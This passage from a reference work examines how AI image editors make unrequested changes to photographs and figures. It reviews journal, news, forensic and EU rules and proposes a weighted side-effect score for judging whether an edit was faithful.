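| JCB | No separate ban, but AI use must not breach the image rules | No separate ban; authors must document AI-generated content |

The policies on illustrations conflict. A researcher who uses AI to generate an explanatory diagram of a cell may publish it in *Cell* with a disclosure, but would need special permission to publish it in *Science*. The policies on research images may differ less than they seem to, since "visualisations of research data" could mean graphs and not blots or micrographs.

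Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* tells authors to adjust brightness, contrast and colour balance only with established image-processing software. Its examples of inappropriate use include altering microscopy images and blots with AI, with no exception for genuine data. The main ban is clumsily worded, because it refers to images of data "not directly obtained in the research", which might seem to leave genuine data unprotected. Springer Nature's guidance on AI-generated content is looser and allows adjustments to brightness or contrast that do not obscure the original information.

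Elsevier's version is easier to apply because an editor only needs to know which tool the author used. Under Springer Nature's or JCB's version, someone has to establish that the tool did nothing else. Elsevier makes an exception for AI that is part of the research method, such as AI-assisted imaging, if the authors describe it in enough detail for others to reproduce it. A laboratory could therefore process all its scans with a documented AI system, but an author couldn't use a chatbot to tidy up the finished figure.

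Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, takes a similar position for computational biology. She would prohibit asking a chatbot to smooth a plot to make its trend look more convincing, and warns that even innocent-seeming requests to recolour a figure or rescale its axes can encourage manipulation. She recommends producing figures with deterministic scripts, which give the same output from the same data and leave a record that others can check.

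### Can experts spot an altered figure?

A ban on AI-altered images is hard to enforce if nobody can recognise them. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested this with 104 images. Half were authentic images from 16 published studies, showing either western blots or tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. The other half were the same images altered with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0.

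The researchers set out to forge results. In one sample prompt, they told the model to preserve the background and reverse the protein trend. They refined each forgery over an average of five to ten attempts and discarded the failures, but did not retouch the images they kept.

Twenty-four researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers, then judged which pictures were authentic. Their mean accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. They labeled 38.5% of the forgeries as fake, and the same share of the genuine images.

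Three commercial AI detectors scored 0.790, 0.733 and 0.485 on the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of such tools. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Luo and colleagues concluded that even the best detector was not reliable enough for routine use on these images, partly because false alarms could start needless investigations. The companies had designed the detectors mainly for general pictures, so a specialised tool might do better.

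The experiment does not show how often an AI editor alters a figure by accident, or how visible the accidental changes are. The researchers asked for the changes they studied and kept only the successful forgeries. Accidental changes are not selected this way, so some would be as crude as the gibberish on the Westbrook drug packages. The experiment also covered only two kinds of image.

It does show that a generative editor can reverse the result in a figure without leaving signs that experts notice. An unrequested change to a band could look just as natural, so inspecting the output alone is a weak check. The older screening method may not help much either. Journal editors following the Council's advice push brightness and contrast to extremes and look for breaks in the pattern of background pixels, which can reveal a pasted or erased patch. An AI editor that regenerates the entire picture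 may not leave such breaks.

A better AI detector would solve only part of the problem, because it estimates whether AI made a picture, not what changed in it. Even a perfect detector would flag both a blot that the AI editor had reproduced faithfully and one that had lost a band.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require uncropped raw images at submission, check the files' metadata, and ask reviewers to look for biological inconsistencies, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight. Of these checks, only a comparison with the raw image would reveal an accidental change that is biologically plausible. An author who has kept the source image can make the same comparison before submitting.

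## What forensic imaging rules require

Forensic examiners must keep the source image, but they may do much more to a copy than a news photographer or a biologist could. They may filter out the weave of a fabric to reveal a mark on it, or digitally flatten a poster photographed around a pole. *Image Processing Guidelines*, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body whose members include law-enforcement agencies, describes both techniques. A news editor would reject both pictures, since one edit removes something the camera recorded and the other distorts the shape of what it recorded. Examiners need this freedom because the detail that matters in a case may be invisible in the original.

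### Conditions for processing an image

SWGDE accepts any change made through image processing if the examiner meets four conditions:

- Preserve the original and process only a working copy.
- Document the steps so that a comparably trained person could understand them and extract comparable information from the image.
- Present the result as a processed image.
- Follow the rest of the guidelines, which warn against adding misleading artefacts or losing detail in a way that could lead to a wrong interpretation.

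The standards organisation ASTM International sets nearly identical conditions in its *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing*. ASTM first approved the guide in 2012, and the 2021 edition, E2825-21, replaced one from 2019. In summer 2026, SWGDE's *Current Documents* page still listed the 8 February 2016 version of its own text, which predates instruction-based editors.

The Westbrook police would have met only the first condition. They still had the original photograph, so they could correct the mistake within two days. But nobody had recorded what ChatGPT did to the picture, and the department had presented the result as an ordinary photograph. The forensic rules did not formally apply to a Facebook post, but following the third condition would have warned readers that the picture had been edited.

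How much an examiner must write down depends on how people will use the image. *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement*, from the Scientific Working Group on Imaging Technology (SWGIT), says the record should let other professionals produce comparable results. The FBI founded SWGIT, which ceased work in 2015. The International Association for Identification collected the group's final texts in *SWGIT Guidelines* (2016) and kept using them to certify forensic photographers. For a picture that only shows what a witness or camera saw, such as a general crime scene photograph, a standard written procedure is enough. If an expert will analyse the picture, the examiner must record every technique in order. An entry for sharpening might give the software version, a strength of 100%, a distance of 1.5 pixels and a threshold of 3 levels.

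SWGIT discouraged examiners from documenting the change in every pixel because this would add nothing of value. That makes sense for conventional software, since anyone with the original image and the settings can rerun the filter and calculate every difference. With an instruction-based editor, a log entry such as "added a badge" is not enough to work out what happened to the packages beside it, so the pixel differences are worth recording.

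Forensic laboratories can ban particular tools. SWGIT's sample procedure for fingerprints allows brightness, contrast and colour adjustments but prohibits the rubber stamp, airbrush, paintbrush, paint bucket, eraser and blur tools. Most of these prohibited tools let the operator paint over or replace part of a print that an examiner may later compare with a suspect's.

### Enhancement, restoration and lost information

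SWGDE distinguishes two purposes of processing. *Enhancement* is meant to improve how an image looks, for example by raising the contrast. *Restoration* is meant to undo a particular kind of damage, such as motion blur or the distortion of a fish-eye lens. An examiner who restores an image makes a stronger claim about the scene, and so needs an accurate description of the damage.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a camera moved sideways during the exposure, so that each recorded pixel is the average of one point in the scene and the point to its left:

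gᵢ = (fᵢ + fᵢ₋₁) / 2,

where f is the true brightness and g is the recorded one. The first point lies on a border known to have a brightness of 10, and the next three points are 90, 30 and 70. The camera records 50, 60 and 50. An examiner who knows the blur can rearrange the formula to fᵢ = 2gᵢ − fᵢ₋₁ and work along the row, which gives 90, 30 and 70 again. The record contained the detail all along, although nobody could see it.

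The method can amplify noise. If the camera had recorded the first value as 52 instead of 50, the same calculation would give 94, 26 and 74. An error of 2 in one pixel would become an error of 4 in each of the three pixels. SWGDE warns that noise, an inaccurate description of the blur, and lost information all limit how far an examiner can restore an image.

Information is lost when different scenes would produce the same record. Without the known border, a record of 50, 50 and 50 could come from a plain grey surface or from stripes that alternate between 40 and 60. No calculation on those three numbers can determine which. SWGDE's general rule is that totally lost information "cannot be replaced", although partial restoration may still succeed.

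### Why AI upscaling is different

An AI upscaler can produce a sharp picture of the stripes anyway, and the picture may be accurate. But the stripes would come partly from the upscaler's training images, and the output would not show which parts came from them.

Conventional enlargement also creates pixels, so the guidance for biology journals discourages it. Forensic rules allow it because a known formula calculates the new values from the recorded ones. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2023) describes the usual methods and recommends nearest neighbour for taking measurements or for small objects such as a weapon in someone's hand. It also notes that enlarging a picture adds no detail beyond what was recorded.

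| Process | Where the new pixel values come from | Can another examiner repeat it? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour enlargement | Copies of neighbouring pixels | Yes | Curves look jagged |
| Bicubic enlargement | A weighted combination of 16 neighbouring pixels | Yes | Soft edges and halos |
| Removal of a known blur | The recorded pixels and a description of the blur | Yes, with the same description and settings | Amplified noise |
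| AI upscaling | The recorded pixels and patterns learned from other images | Only with the same model, settings and random numbers | Sharp but false detail |

More realistic detail can make an estimate less accurate. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, cites a 2024 proof that generative restoration becomes more uncertain as its output looks more realistic. At perfect realism, the uncertainty is at least twice that of the restoration problem itself.

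Squared error doubles in a similar way in the striped example. Suppose the examiner knows that the surface had stripes but not whether a given pixel was 40 or 60. A grey estimate of 50 is always wrong by 10, so its squared error is 100. In a realistic picture, the pixel must be either 40 or 60. A random choice between them is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, so its average squared error is 200, even though the striped picture looks much more like a photograph than the grey one.

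This kind of false detail appeared in a widely shared picture in January 2026. Someone had used AI to sharpen an extremely blurry video frame of immigration officers struggling with Alex Pretti shortly before the shooting that killed him. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, noted that one officer in the enhanced picture had no head or hands. The International Documentary Association noted that some viewers also mistook the phone in Pretti's hand for a gun. Viewers may find a misleading object in a hand harder to recognize as an error than a missing head.

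Invented detail can mislead software too. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) describes a facial recognition system that matched a poor security camera image to the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After AI sharpened and enlarged the face, the search no longer returned that person. The document does not prohibit AI processing before a search, but it urges extreme caution. It also requires examiners to judge any possible match against the unedited original, so a false detail could waste an investigator's time but would not become part of the final comparison.

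### Can a generative editor be repeatable and predictable?

SWGDE says that forensic processing should change images in a "controlled, predictable, and repeatable manner". SWGIT's earlier *Best Practices for Automated Image Processing* warned that reducing a complex operation to a "button-push" can encourage people to use it without understanding what it does to the picture. Practitioners must know how the tool works, that it works, and when to use it. Users of an instruction-based editor type a sentence instead of pressing a button, but they have the same difficulty understanding what the software does to the picture.

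Repeatability is the easiest of SWGDE's three demands to meet. A number called the seed determines a diffusion editor's starting noise. Someone running an open model can record the seed, the model version, the source image, the instruction and the settings. Rerunning the edit with them should then give the same output, apart from small differences between computers. This is harder with an online service if users can't set the seed or the provider replaces the model.

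A fixed seed lets an examiner repeat an edit, but not predict or explain it. If the editor turned "Suboxone" into gibberish once, it would produce the same gibberish on every run with that seed. A second examiner could confirm that the first had reported the procedure honestly, but neither could say why the lettering changed or whether the editor would damage the next label. With bicubic enlargement, by contrast, an examiner can work out in advance what will happen to any pixel.

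The examiner would learn more by running the editor with several seeds. If a word on a package came out differently each time, the source image evidently had not determined how the editor drew it. But agreement between runs would not prove that the word was right, because a model trained on far more examples of one brand name than another might draw the same wrong name every time.

According to the International Association for Identification's copy of the SWGIT guidelines, practitioners need to understand a tool's basic principles but not necessarily its mathematical details. SWGIT also treated processing that a camera performs outside the user's control as part of normal camera function. That exemption dates from 2010 and is lenient when applied to modern phones, which may apply learned models before they save a picture.

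SWGIT advises practitioners not to use a tool whose underlying principles they cannot sufficiently understand. A developer could argue that examiners understand the basic principles of a diffusion editor well enough, and that testing should settle the rest. A laboratory could degrade thousands of sharp photographs, restore them with the editor, and count how often it changed a digit or a face. The resulting error rate would be useful evidence, but SWGIT also requires users to recognise the artefacts a tool is likely to produce and to notice when it has failed. That is very difficult when a wrong digit looks natural, even for someone who knows the average error rate.

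SWGIT also recommended validating software again after a major update. A change of model could easily count as one, so a laboratory that relied on an online editor would need to know when the provider had changed the model.

### State v. Puloka

A Washington State court considered these questions in March 2024. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders over a 2021 shooting that a bystander filmed on an iPhone. The ten-second original was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, but the defence also wanted to show the jury an AI-enhanced version. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the defence argued that the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation before he fired in self-defence.

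A filmmaker, Brian Racherbaeumer, had processed the video with an AI tool from Topaz Labs and then with Adobe Premiere Pro. The original was blurry, and its edges looked blocky. Racherbaeumer testified that the AI tool added sharpness and definition and smoothed the edges. He acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He did not know which videos the developers had used to train the tool or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

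The prosecution's expert, certified forensic video analyst Grant Fredericks, testified that the enhanced frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals and that some objects had changed shape and colour. He also said the processing had made it impossible to analyse how the original video was compressed. Video files store some frames in full and predict others from neighbouring frames, so an analyst needs to know which kind a frame is before relying on a small detail.

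The number of pixels is the weakest of these objections, because enlarging a frame fourfold in each direction gives sixteen times the pixels by any method, including bicubic enlargement. The changes in shape and colour matter more because they suggest that the tool altered what the camera had recorded.

The court excluded the enhanced video. Washington uses the Frye test, which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The defence needed video producers, who use such tools, to count as part of that community, but the court counted only forensic video analysts. It found that these analysts had not peer-reviewed the Topaz tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

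The court also objected on grounds other than the Frye test. It wrote that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and could confuse the jury. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes the judge's concern about a "trial within a trial" over how the AI model worked. The jury saw the original footage and convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole.

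The ruling strongly supports keeping the original, since the trial could go ahead without the enhanced copy. It is less conclusive about AI enhancement in general, because a trial court's decision does not bind other courts and this defence offered no validation tests or scientific publications supporting the tool. Most American courts now use the Daubert test instead of Frye. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Relating to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* explains that under Daubert, general acceptance is one consideration alongside testing, peer review, error rates and standards for using the method. A well-tested tool might therefore do better in another court. However, Resch knew of no published American decision that had approved video enhanced with generative AI.

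Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force and could not take effect before December 2027, because it still has to go through the Supreme Court and Congress, among other steps. It would have made little difference to a case like Puloka's, because the defence called an expert and the court could already question his method.

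### Content credentials as an edit log

Software can now write part of the processing record itself. Content Credentials, the labels involved in the Photoshop 2027 dispute, follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and OpenAI. A program that supports the standard attaches a record called a manifest to the image. For an edited photograph, the manifest can contain:

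- **Actions**, such as opening, cropping or editing the file, with the software that performed each one. An entry may also give the time, the settings, the part of the image affected, and whether a generative model was involved.
- **Ingredients**, which identify the files that went into the picture, including the source image.
- **A hash of the output**, a short code computed from the file's contents that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered them.
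- **A digital signature**, which shows who issued the manifest and reveals later tampering with it.

If the Westbrook officer had used an editor that recorded all of this, the manifest could have shown which AI model opened and edited the photograph, and when. It might also have included the request to add a patch, if the software recorded the instruction. This would have been enough to correct the department's statement that the picture was not AI-generated.

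It would not have revealed the missing packages. The software writes an entry when it performs an operation, and the standard does not require it to compare the result with the source image. An edit that added only the badge could have the same action entry as one that also garbled every label. Their hashes would differ, but different hashes show only that the files are not identical, and any successful edit changes the file. Even an entry that names the affected region is only the software's report of where it worked. If the program recorded the area the user had selected, and the model also changed something outside it, the entry would be wrong but the signature would still be valid.

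The ingredient record is more useful for finding side effects. If it includes a hash of the source image, an investigator who obtains a file from the officer's phone can check that the editor received the same file, then compare it with the published picture. Without that file, the investigator cannot recover the label's text from the hash. Some programs also store a thumbnail of the source in the manifest, which might be large enough to show that a package is missing from the published picture but too small to read the word "Suboxone".

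## Turning the rules into a specification of a faithful edit

The rules of all three professions mostly list what people must not do to a picture, so using them to grade an AI editor's output requires some rearranging.

### Requested and permissible are separate questions

If a user asks an AI editor to "remove the lamp post behind the speaker" in a news picture, news rules forbid the removal, even if the photographer, the speaker and the picture editor all want it. Whether a change is requested and whether it is permissible are separate questions, so a change to a news picture can be one, both or neither.

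| | Permissible in a news picture | Not permissible in a news picture |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Removing a speck of sensor dust | Removing the lamp post |
| Unrequested | A slight brightening, within normal toning | A different name on the speaker's badge |

A news desk can reject the lamp post edit without measuring anything, because removing the lamp post is unacceptable however carefully the rest of the picture is handled. Someone tidying up a holiday photograph has no reason to follow that rule, but they may still care about the bottom row, and the news rules are useful there. If a profession forbids its members to alter a name even on purpose, altering a name is probably a serious change, and it is no less serious when an AI editor does it by accident. Ordinary users can therefore use the rules as a guide to how bad each side effect is, without being restricted in what they ask for.

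### Attributes, tolerances and weights

The specification that follows is this reference's own construction, not an existing standard. It has five steps.

1. List the attributes of the source image that an edit could change. An attribute here is a property of one particular thing, such as the text on the badge or the tone of the whole frame.
2. Cross out the attributes that the instruction asks to change, and those that have to change as a result.
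3. For each remaining attribute *a*, measure the distance dₐ between the source and the output, from 0 (identical) to 100 (nothing of the original left).
4. Subtract a tolerance tₐ, which is the amount of change that the intended use of the picture can bear. Count a negative result as zero.
5. Multiply the result by a weight wₐ, which reflects how much that attribute matters for the intended use, and add up the results.

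In symbols,

side-effect score = Σ wₐ × max(0, dₐ − tₐ),

where the sum covers only the attributes that are neither requested nor entailed. It has a similar form to an impact penalty, which some AI safety researchers subtract from an agent's reward according to how far the agent changes the world.

Each attribute has to belong to a particular thing in the image, because a request usually concerns only one thing. If "objects" were a single attribute, a request to remove a lamp post would also allow the editor to delete a bench. Side effects can also occur within the edited object, such as when a user asks for a new colour and the object's shape changes too. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025), a dataset and benchmark for image editing, includes a checklist that covers this case.

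The max in the formula stops one attribute from compensating for another. Without it, an attribute that changed less than its tolerance would contribute a negative number, so a well-preserved background could cancel out the penalty for a garbled badge.

The professional rules supply the tolerances fairly directly, and the weights more loosely.

| Attribute | What the distance measures | Tolerance | Weight |
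|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | How far a face or body departs from the source | None: World Press Photo treats even a mark on the skin as content | High: the NPPA forbids misrepresenting subjects |
| Objects | Things added, removed or replaced | None: AP forbids altering any element | High: World Press Photo's organisers exclude such entries themselves |
| Text | Share of characters that differ | None: the JCB guideline protects every specific feature | High if the text is evidence: SWGDE warns against losing detail that affects interpretation |
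| Counts | Change in the number of similar things | None: Reuters forbids adding or taking away information | High: Reuters dropped Hajj after the extra flares and smoke |
| Position | How far something moved | None: the NPPA and JCB both forbid moving things | High if someone will measure the picture, as forensic examiners do |
| Tone | Shift in brightness or colour | Some: normal toning in news, or one function for the whole image in science | Low in news; high in science, where brightness may be the data |
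| Texture | Fine detail lost or invented | A little: World Press Photo allows limited noise reduction | High in forensic work, where invented detail can look like evidence |

In practice, a tolerance of zero has to mean no change that the measuring method can reliably detect. Some attributes overlap. A packet that vanishes from a table changes both the objects and their number, and the score should count the loss only once. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked an AI model to list the unintended changes in an edit. The model sometimes split one change into several entries or repeated it in different words, so they had a second model merge the entries before counting. Under this specification, an object count is most useful for things too alike to match one by one, such as people in a crowd.

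The weights require more judgement because the rules contain no numbers. The consequences for breaking the rules range from remaking a figure to losing a paper's acceptance. They rank changes by severity, but they don't determine whether a wrong name is five or fifty times as bad as a colour cast.

The separate score for whether the editor did what the user asked should also cover requested changes that go too far, such as turning a picture orange when the user asked for it to be slightly warmer.

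Forensic practice adds two duties that a formula cannot replace. The editor, or the person using it, should keep the source image, since nobody can calculate a distance without it. They should also report all changes, including unrequested ones, with the output. A newspaper reader might learn from a side-effect score that something is wrong with a picture, but would need a list of changes to learn that the speaker's name is wrong.

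### The lamp post example

Suppose the speaker's badge reads "MARTINEZ". The editor removes the lamp post and its shadow, but it also changes the badge to "MARTIMEX" and makes the whole frame slightly warmer. Two of the eight letters are wrong, so the text distance is 25. The colour values have moved by an average of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the tone distance is about 2.

The table shows this output's scores under three profiles, each a set of tolerances and weights for one use. The scientific profile is meant for researchers who will measure colours in the photograph. All the numbers are illustrative.

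| Change | News | Scientific | Family album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp post gone (requested) | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Shadow gone (entailed) | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Two letters wrong on the badge | 10 × (25 − 0) = 250 | 10 × (25 − 0) = 250 | 1 × (25 − 10) = 15 |
| Frame slightly warmer | 0, within a tolerance of 3 | 10 × (2 − 0) = 20 | 0, within a tolerance of 5 |
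| **Side-effect score** | **250** | **270** | **15** |
| Is removing the lamp post permissible? | No | No | Yes |

The warmer colours count only under the scientific profile, because the editor doesn't give the researchers a function to disclose. If the researchers found a single simple function that accounted for the whole colour shift, they could report it and set that distance to zero.

Scores are useful for comparing different outputs under the same profile. Doubling every weight in a profile would double its scores without changing the picture, so the table does not show that the edit is 18 times worse in a science journal than in a family album. Suppose a second editor leaves the badge and the colours alone but smooths the speaker's face, for an identity distance of 6. If the news profile gives identity a weight of 10 and no tolerance, this edit scores 60, much better than the first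 editor's 250, so a newspaper should prefer it. The family profile might give identity the same weight but a tolerance of 1. The second edit would then score 50, worse than the first editor's 15, and the family should prefer the first.

This result also depends on the scale used for the distances. Giving the smoothed face a distance of 3 instead of 6 would more than halve its score, so the measurements already include part of the judgement about what matters.

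A scale that ignores the picture's use can't make these distinctions. *Trust Your Critic* (2026), a paper on training image editors, includes a five-point scale for consistency with the source. An output gets 4 if it has one significant unintended change, one or two minor ones, or both. A judge who considered the colour shift minor would give the lamp post picture a 4 whether they thought the wrong name was significant or minor, and whether the picture was for a newspaper or an album.

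### Disputed entailments

Crossing out entailed changes is necessary, but an editor's developer could then excuse almost any side effect by calling it entailed. Under the test from the start of this reference, a change is entailed if the requested change would look wrong or physically impossible without it. Removing a lamp post's shadow along with the lamp post passes this test, because a shadow with no lamp post looks wrong.

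The test also settles some less obvious cases. When Chen and colleagues told their own editor to "include a delicious cake", it added the cake but replaced a dish already in the image. They call the request ambiguous and the result a failure. A cake beside the dish would have looked normal, so if there was room for both, losing the dish was a side effect.

Other cases are open to argument. Suppose the lamp was lit and cast a glow on the speaker's shoulder, and the editor removed the glow along with the post. Someone who thinks of the lamp post as the source of the light would call the glow's removal entailed, but someone who only wanted a cleaner background might disagree, since few viewers would notice a glow with no visible source.

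One way to handle the disagreement is to calculate the score with and without the glow. If the shoulder's tone changed by 8, counting the glow would add 2 × (8 − 3) = 10 points under the news profile, where tone has a weight of 2, raising the score from 250 to 260. The wrong name matters so much more that whether to count the glow hardly matters. Under the scientific profile, counting it would raise the score from 270 to 350, so the researchers would need to decide whether to include it.

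The area behind the lamp post is harder still. *Trust Your Critic* describes the background that appears after an object is removed as a natural consequence of the edit. The request therefore entails filling the area, but does not determine what to fill it with. More bricks are a safe guess if the post stood in front of a brick wall, but if it hid half of a bystander's face, the editor has to invent the hidden half. The source image does not show what was there, so there is nothing to calculate a distance from. The report of changes should therefore mark the filled area as invented, even though the score leaves it out.

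### Vague requests

The second step is difficult with a request such as "make it look better", which doesn't say which attributes may change. *Editor's Choice* (2026), a paper on abstract editing requests, uses the term *editing degrees of freedom* for the range of valid interpretations that an instruction allows. The range also depends on the image, so the same request to "adjust for a younger audience" may take little guesswork with one image and a great deal with another. *Editor's Choice* warns that strictly quantifying this range soon becomes a philosophical problem.

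Editing models have responded to vague requests in quite different ways. In a few examples in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025), a model called VAREdit made no visible change when told to make a picture "look better", which avoided side effects but was useless. When told to "make the sky louder", it removed a cloud. That change is hard to classify because "louder" has no clear visual meaning.

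*WiseEdit* (2025), another benchmark, has its automated judge infer which elements a vague instruction is meant to change and treat everything else as something to preserve. This is sensible, but two judges could infer different elements. The line between content and tone offers a more predictable default, under which a vague request would permit only tonal adjustments. "Make it look better" would then allow better contrast but not a slimmer face, and a request for a more dramatic sky would allow stronger colours but not different clouds.

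The default will sometimes be too cautious, because a user who wants a better-looking portrait may well want a pimple removed. The editor could offer this as a second step, and the user would lose little by having to say yes. The default also fails when changing the tone cannot satisfy the request. Adapting a poster for a younger audience, for example, takes more than a change in contrast, so the editor has to choose some new content or ask what the user has in mind.

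### Who sets the weights

The people who build a benchmark usually choose its weights. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) marks each edit for following the instruction, preserving unrelated content, and visual quality, then combines the marks in a weighted geometric mean, which raises each mark to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for general edits, but 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for visual puzzles, such as finding the best path. An output marked 5 for following the instruction, 2 for preservation and 5 for visual quality therefore scores about 3.5 as a general edit but about 4.2 as a puzzle.

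The lower weight on preservation may be reasonable for a puzzle, where the solution matters most. But it reflects the benchmark's purpose, and a newspaper or a family may have other purposes. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* also has a safeguard that a plain sum lacks. If any mark is as low as 1, the whole edit gets that mark. A news profile could similarly reject any picture with an unrequested change of content, which is closer to how World Press Photo treats content than adding up points is.

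*I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about what people would choose for private pictures. Twelve people in Australia used a version of FLUX.1 Kontext to edit their own photographs, taken about one, five and ten years earlier. They made 133 requests in total and then discussed the results in interviews.

Nine of the 12 participants treated some parts of a photograph as editable and others as off limits. They freely changed or extended the surroundings but wanted the people to remain themselves. One said that altering a face made the photo feel like "looking at another person". The participants also rated how real each edited photo looked, with 3 meaning as real as the original. Edits to the environment averaged 4.16 and edits to faces averaged 2.80.

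This supports a high weight on identity in the family profile. Still, people sometimes want faces changed, since 16 of the requests were for face edits and two participants liked their new smiles. The low ratings may also partly reflect the editor's trouble with faces. Some Asian participants disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles it gave them. The study covered only 12 people and one editor, so it suggests which attributes matter most but is not enough to set the size of any weight.

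Errors in text mattered less than a journalist might expect. One woman asked the editor to tidy some "Happy Birthday" balloons, and it misspelled "Birthday" and changed other details in the background. She still liked the result and rated it 4 for realness, because the neat balloons matched what she remembered from when she opened the door.

Another participant asked the editor to remove the people in the background, and it also deleted a pier that was a landmark. For a moment, she was no longer sure where the photograph had been taken. A stranger setting the weights could not have known that this apparently unimportant object identified the place. Wu and colleagues suggest giving users a brush to mark landmarks, signs and dates for protection. In the formula, this would let the owner of a photograph raise the weights of particular things in it.

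But owners should not always have the final say. The person who edits a news photograph, a journal figure or a picture shown to a jury isn't the one who might be misled by it. If the White House had chosen the weights for its picture of Levy Armstrong's arrest, it could have given her expression a weight of zero. When other people will rely on a picture, the newspaper, journal or court that receives it should set the profile.

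### The EU exemption for standard editing

European Union law already has something like a tolerance. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs as AI-generated or manipulated, in a form that software can read. The duty does not apply when a system only assists with "standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning.

Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, pointed out that the Act defines neither standard editing nor substantial alteration. They made two altered copies of a photograph, one with a pistol added and one with the brightness around a hand slightly changed. By a common measure of pixel difference, both copies differed from the original by the same amount, 1.83. If a substantial alteration meant a large change in pixel values, the pistol might have qualified for the exemption. Meding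 and Sorge wanted lawmakers to delete the part about input data and keep the part about meaning.

Lawmakers have kept both parts, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) now put most of the emphasis on meaning. Under the guidelines, an edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". They exempt edits such as noise reduction, minor colour adjustments, and removing dust or red-eye. They require marking when an edit replaces a face or changes a body's shape, and also when it adds or removes objects or people in a way that alters the picture's meaning and substance.

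Some of these examples are more lenient than the professional rules. AP forbids removing red-eye, and the NPPA forbids extending the canvas, but the Commission exempts filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio. The guidelines also make some allowance for how people will use a picture. On deep fakes, which have a separate labelling duty, they say removing a passer-by may be insignificant, but substantial edits to the background of a journalistic image may affect whether people see it as authentic. By the same reasoning, removing the lamp post would probably be a minor edit in a family photograph but might not be in a news picture.

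Unrequested changes complicate the exemption, because under the guidelines it depends on how far the AI system altered the picture, not on what the user told it to do. If Nine's account of the altered Georgie Purcell photograph is right, staff only wanted the picture to fit the screen, and filling in pixels for that purpose is exempt. But the edit also changed the shape of her body, which is on the list of changes that require marking. A provider therefore cannot tell from the instruction alone whether an output is exempt. It must either check what the editor changed or mark every output.

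The duty to mark has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. An earlier draft of the guidelines would have required marking when a black-and-white picture was converted to colour, the law firm Covington reported, but the final version lists this edit as exempt.

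The exemption also determines only whether a provider must mark an output, while the specification is about whether the edit was faithful. An exempt edit could still break AP's rules, and a picture that needs a mark might contain exactly the changes its owner asked for.

### Do these rules fit private and artistic pictures?

The professional codes protect people who rely on pictures made by someone else, so they arguably have little to do with people editing their own photographs, who have nobody to deceive. Wu and colleagues found that their participants cared more about how an event had felt than about what the camera recorded. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day, but her photograph looked overcast, so she had the editor add sunshine. In the NPPA's contest, turning a grey sky blue would count as manipulation. Wu and colleagues argue that such inaccuracies are often what the user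 intended and not failures of the system.

The specification also allows the sunshine. She requested it, so it doesn't count towards the score, and a family profile doesn't prohibit it. The news rules apply only if the editor also changed something she hadn't mentioned, and then they only rank such changes by severity, not prohibit them. They suggest, for example, that a different face is more serious than a softer shadow.

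This reply only partly succeeds, because the professional order does not always carry over. The participants shared the news photographers' concern for faces, but at least one didn't mind a misspelled word that would have ruined a news picture. The professional order is therefore best used as a default that the owner of a private picture can change. An artist who welcomes surprises could set every weight to zero. The score would then always be zero, which is correct if no side effect would bother the artist.

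However, a family photograph may later be used in a news report or as evidence in court, where the weights chosen for a family album would be wrong. If the family has kept the original, a journalist or an examiner can score the edit again under a stricter profile, or use the original instead.

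## Measuring change outside the edit region

The side-effect score needs a distance for every attribute that should have stayed the same. Most published measurements instead use a single distance between source and output, computed over everything outside the edit region. This method needs no list of attributes and works on thousands of images, but the result depends on where the region's boundary lies and which distance the researchers choose.

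### Fixing the edit region

Qian, Lu and colleagues (2025) built *GIE-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,080 edits, with 120 in each of nine types, such as removing an object or changing a colour. They used the language model GPT-4 to identify the object to edit from each instruction, for example "the green bus". Detection software drew a box around that object, segmentation software traced its outline, and people checked the resulting mask. Inverting the mask gives the part of the picture that should stay unchanged.

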